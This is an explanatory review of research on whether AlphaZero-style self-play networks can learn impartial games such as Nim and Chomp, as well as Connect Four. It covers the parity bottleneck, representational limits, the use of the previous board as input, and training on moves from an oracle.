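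In the experiment, self-play supplied moves that were good enough for a learner to store. But the game had only 3,840 positions, most of which a table can memorise, so the result doesn't show that self-play would supply equally good moves in a game with 645,120. It also doesn't show that parity was the reason the table did better than the network. A network with only 128 memory units, given long rows of 1s and 0s, might have struggled with other complicated rules too. Zhou and Riis tried adding LSTM layers, but this often made training unstable.

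The results for value also fit poorly with Zhou and Riis's explanation. The value head is the part that has to determine whether the nim-sum is zero, yet the value network was about as accurate as the value table, and the network did worse only in its choice of moves. Zhou and Riis suggest that a single number is easier to generalise than a whole list of move probabilities. This measure of accuracy may also hide the difference, since most positions are wins.

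In the second control, Zhou and Riis used a partisan version of Nim in which the first player may take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the second only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player who has no counters left to take loses. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time to make them last, and the player with more counters wins.

The same kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds. In one position where both players had eight counters left, it gave a combined probability of 93% to the first player's single-counter moves and 83% to the second player's.

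Partisan Nim removes parity, but it also removes most of the other difficulties. Taking one counter is right in every position, so the policy needs the heap sizes only to avoid empty heaps. The first player starts with 15 counters against 10 and can waste some and still win, whereas a single mistake in ordinary Nim turns a win into a loss. A better control would be a game without parity where the best move still depends on the whole position and a single mistake still turns a win into a loss.

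Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style methods cannot master Nim. They also point out that their network reads the heaps in order, even though the order has no effect on the game. They suggest that an architecture without this mismatch might learn better.

### Can a network represent the rule at all?

A network might fail at Nim because no setting of its weights can express the right rule, or because training does not find the right setting. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved a result of the first kind for a restricted type of network, with a fixed number of layers and units that are either on or off. Each unit's weights and threshold come from a range that does not grow with the board, so a small number of inputs is always enough to switch it on. Riis showed that these networks can compute no more than shallow circuits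 of simple logic gates can. Earlier mathematicians had proved that such circuits cannot compute parity for inputs of every length without becoming impractically large.

The proof does not cover the network that Zhou and Riis trained, which used ordinary arithmetic. It also concerns boards that grow without limit, so it does not show what a network can do on a board with five or seven heaps.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a Nim-playing network whose designers calculated its weights from the theory of the game instead of training them. This version of Nim has three heaps of up to seven counters each, which gives 512 positions. A complete check of the game tree confirmed that the network never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. A suitable network can therefore represent perfect play at this size, and the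 harder problem seems to be finding such weights through training.

### Showing the network the previous board

Riis also proposed giving the network the previous position along with the current one. The current heaps are enough to determine the best move, but the previous position can make that move much easier to calculate.

Suppose a player has left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero. The opponent takes one counter from the heap of 5, leaving 3, 4 and 6. Comparing the two boards shows that 5 (101 in binary) has become 4 (100), so the last digit has flipped. The player can restore the nim-sum to zero by flipping the last digit of another heap. Flipping it in the 6 would give 7, which is illegal because it adds a counter, but flipping it in the 3 gives 2. The player therefore takes one counter from the heap of 3, leaving 2, 4 and 6.

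This rule needs the parity of only two numbers, however many heaps there are. Riis tested it on Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He generated a million examples, each containing a board whose nim-sum was zero, the board after a random move by the opponent, and all the winning replies. Two small networks learned to predict a winning reply, one from the current board alone and the other from both boards.

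The network with one board chose a winning move about 8% of the time. By a rough count, a random legal move would win 7% of the time, so the network had learned very little. The network with both boards reached 53.8% after 23 passes through the data, 87.6% after 45 and 99.998% after 178.

The failure with one board supports Zhou and Riis's explanation better than their own controls do, because every training label was correct and no self-play was involved. But the evidence comes from one training run per network and from many more heaps, so it does not rule out other problems in the original study.

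The network with both boards also learned in stages. After 23 passes, it chose the wrong move in 46,206 of 100,000 test positions. All but two of those moves would have corrected every digit of the nim-sum except the last, so by then the network had learned most of the rule. Riis does not know why the last digit took so much longer, and he did not examine the network's activations.

Riis's rule works only if the player's previous move left a nim-sum of zero. If that move left a nim-sum of 5, copying the opponent's change leaves 5 again and gives the opponent a winning position. The rule also doesn't help with the first move of a game. It resembles the shortcut in the game of fifteen counters, which worked only while play followed the usual pattern. A player who starts correctly and then follows Riis's rule will beat any opponent, and so is a champion, but needs some other way to judge an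 arbitrary position. All of Riis's examples satisfied the condition, and he has not shown that an agent would discover the rule through self-play.

### Chomp and Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested extra boards in an actual self-play system. One of their games was Chomp, an impartial game that starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player removes a square along with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the poisoned square at the top left loses.

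The first player can always win from a full rectangle with more than one square, but no one knows a general rule for finding the winning first move. Kong and colleagues therefore calculated Grundy numbers by working through the possible positions. The resulting oracle identifies the winning moves but doesn't provide a simple feature like the nim-sum.

Square boards are an exception. The first player can take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, or the reverse. The trained agent had learned this strategy, and in the recorded games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards it followed it exactly and never missed a winning move. These games don't show whether it could play other positions on a square board.

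On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, the copying strategy is not available from the start. The other game was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. Kong and colleagues compared a standard agent, one that saw the three most recent boards, and one that also trained on the oracle's moves. They trained each agent three times and recorded 60 games of self-play. They also tested the agents on positions reached by random moves.

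| Game | Agent | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | Three boards | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| | Oracle training | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| | Three boards | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| | Oracle training | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
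| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | Oracle training | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard agent made a mistake on the first move of every game. In the games that Kong and colleagues print in full, it played much better near the end, when few squares remained and the search could reach the final result.

Seeing three boards did not help the agents. Kong and colleagues explain that a move in Nim changes one heap, while a move in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, so comparing boards does not reveal a simple reply. Another possible reason is that Riis's method depends on the player having left the opponent in a losing position, and these agents had already failed to do that on the first move. The result therefore doesn't contradict Riis's findings on Nim.

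In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. In one recorded game, the standard agent started in the second column from the right, which loses against perfect play. Its opponent then made a mistake that gave up the forced win, and the advantage switched sides again later.

The figures for Connect Four probably understate how well the agents played, because the oracle ranks quick wins above slow ones. In the same game, the second player made a move that kept a forced win but delayed it, and this counted as a mistake. Like the Hex agent, this agent had no incentive to win quickly. But a first move that turns a win into a loss is a mistake regardless of how quick wins are ranked.

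All these agents had little training. The Chomp agents played 7,000 games each and the Connect Four agents 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. Kong and colleagues call the standard agents' play strong but not perfect. Some of the mistakes may come from incomplete training, so the results do not show how the agents would play after a longer run.

### What the oracle's moves change

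The third agent used the same search and self-play as the standard one. The only difference was an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{oracle}}$$

The new term is small when the policy head gives most of its probability to the oracle's best moves, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The oracle did not take part in the search or correct the results that trained the value head.

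On the 10 by 11 Chomp board, this change took the agent from no perfect games to 60 out of 60. The network could evidently represent the moves it needed for those games, so the standard agent's failure must have come from its training. The change helped much less in Connect Four, where the first mistake came about four moves later on average, but every game still had at least one.

Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play gives the standard agent poor targets, because players often fail to punish each other's mistakes. To check, they counted losing positions that the player went on to win, which give the value head a wrong label. For the standard agent, these made up 14.4% of losing positions in Connect Four, 3.1% in the smaller Chomp game and 4.3% in the larger one. Training on the oracle's moves raised the share to 17.4% in Connect Four and 14.0% in the smaller Chomp game, even though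 the agents chose better moves. Wrong labels of this kind therefore can't account for the whole difference. The count also leaves out winning positions that the player went on to lose, whose labels are just as wrong.

The perfect games on the larger Chomp board cover only a small part of the game. If the first player makes no mistakes, the second player is always in a losing position and has no correct move, so all 793 moves checked against the oracle were the first player's. The agent missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions on the same board. Even with the oracle's help, it had learned to win from the starting position but not to play every position correctly.
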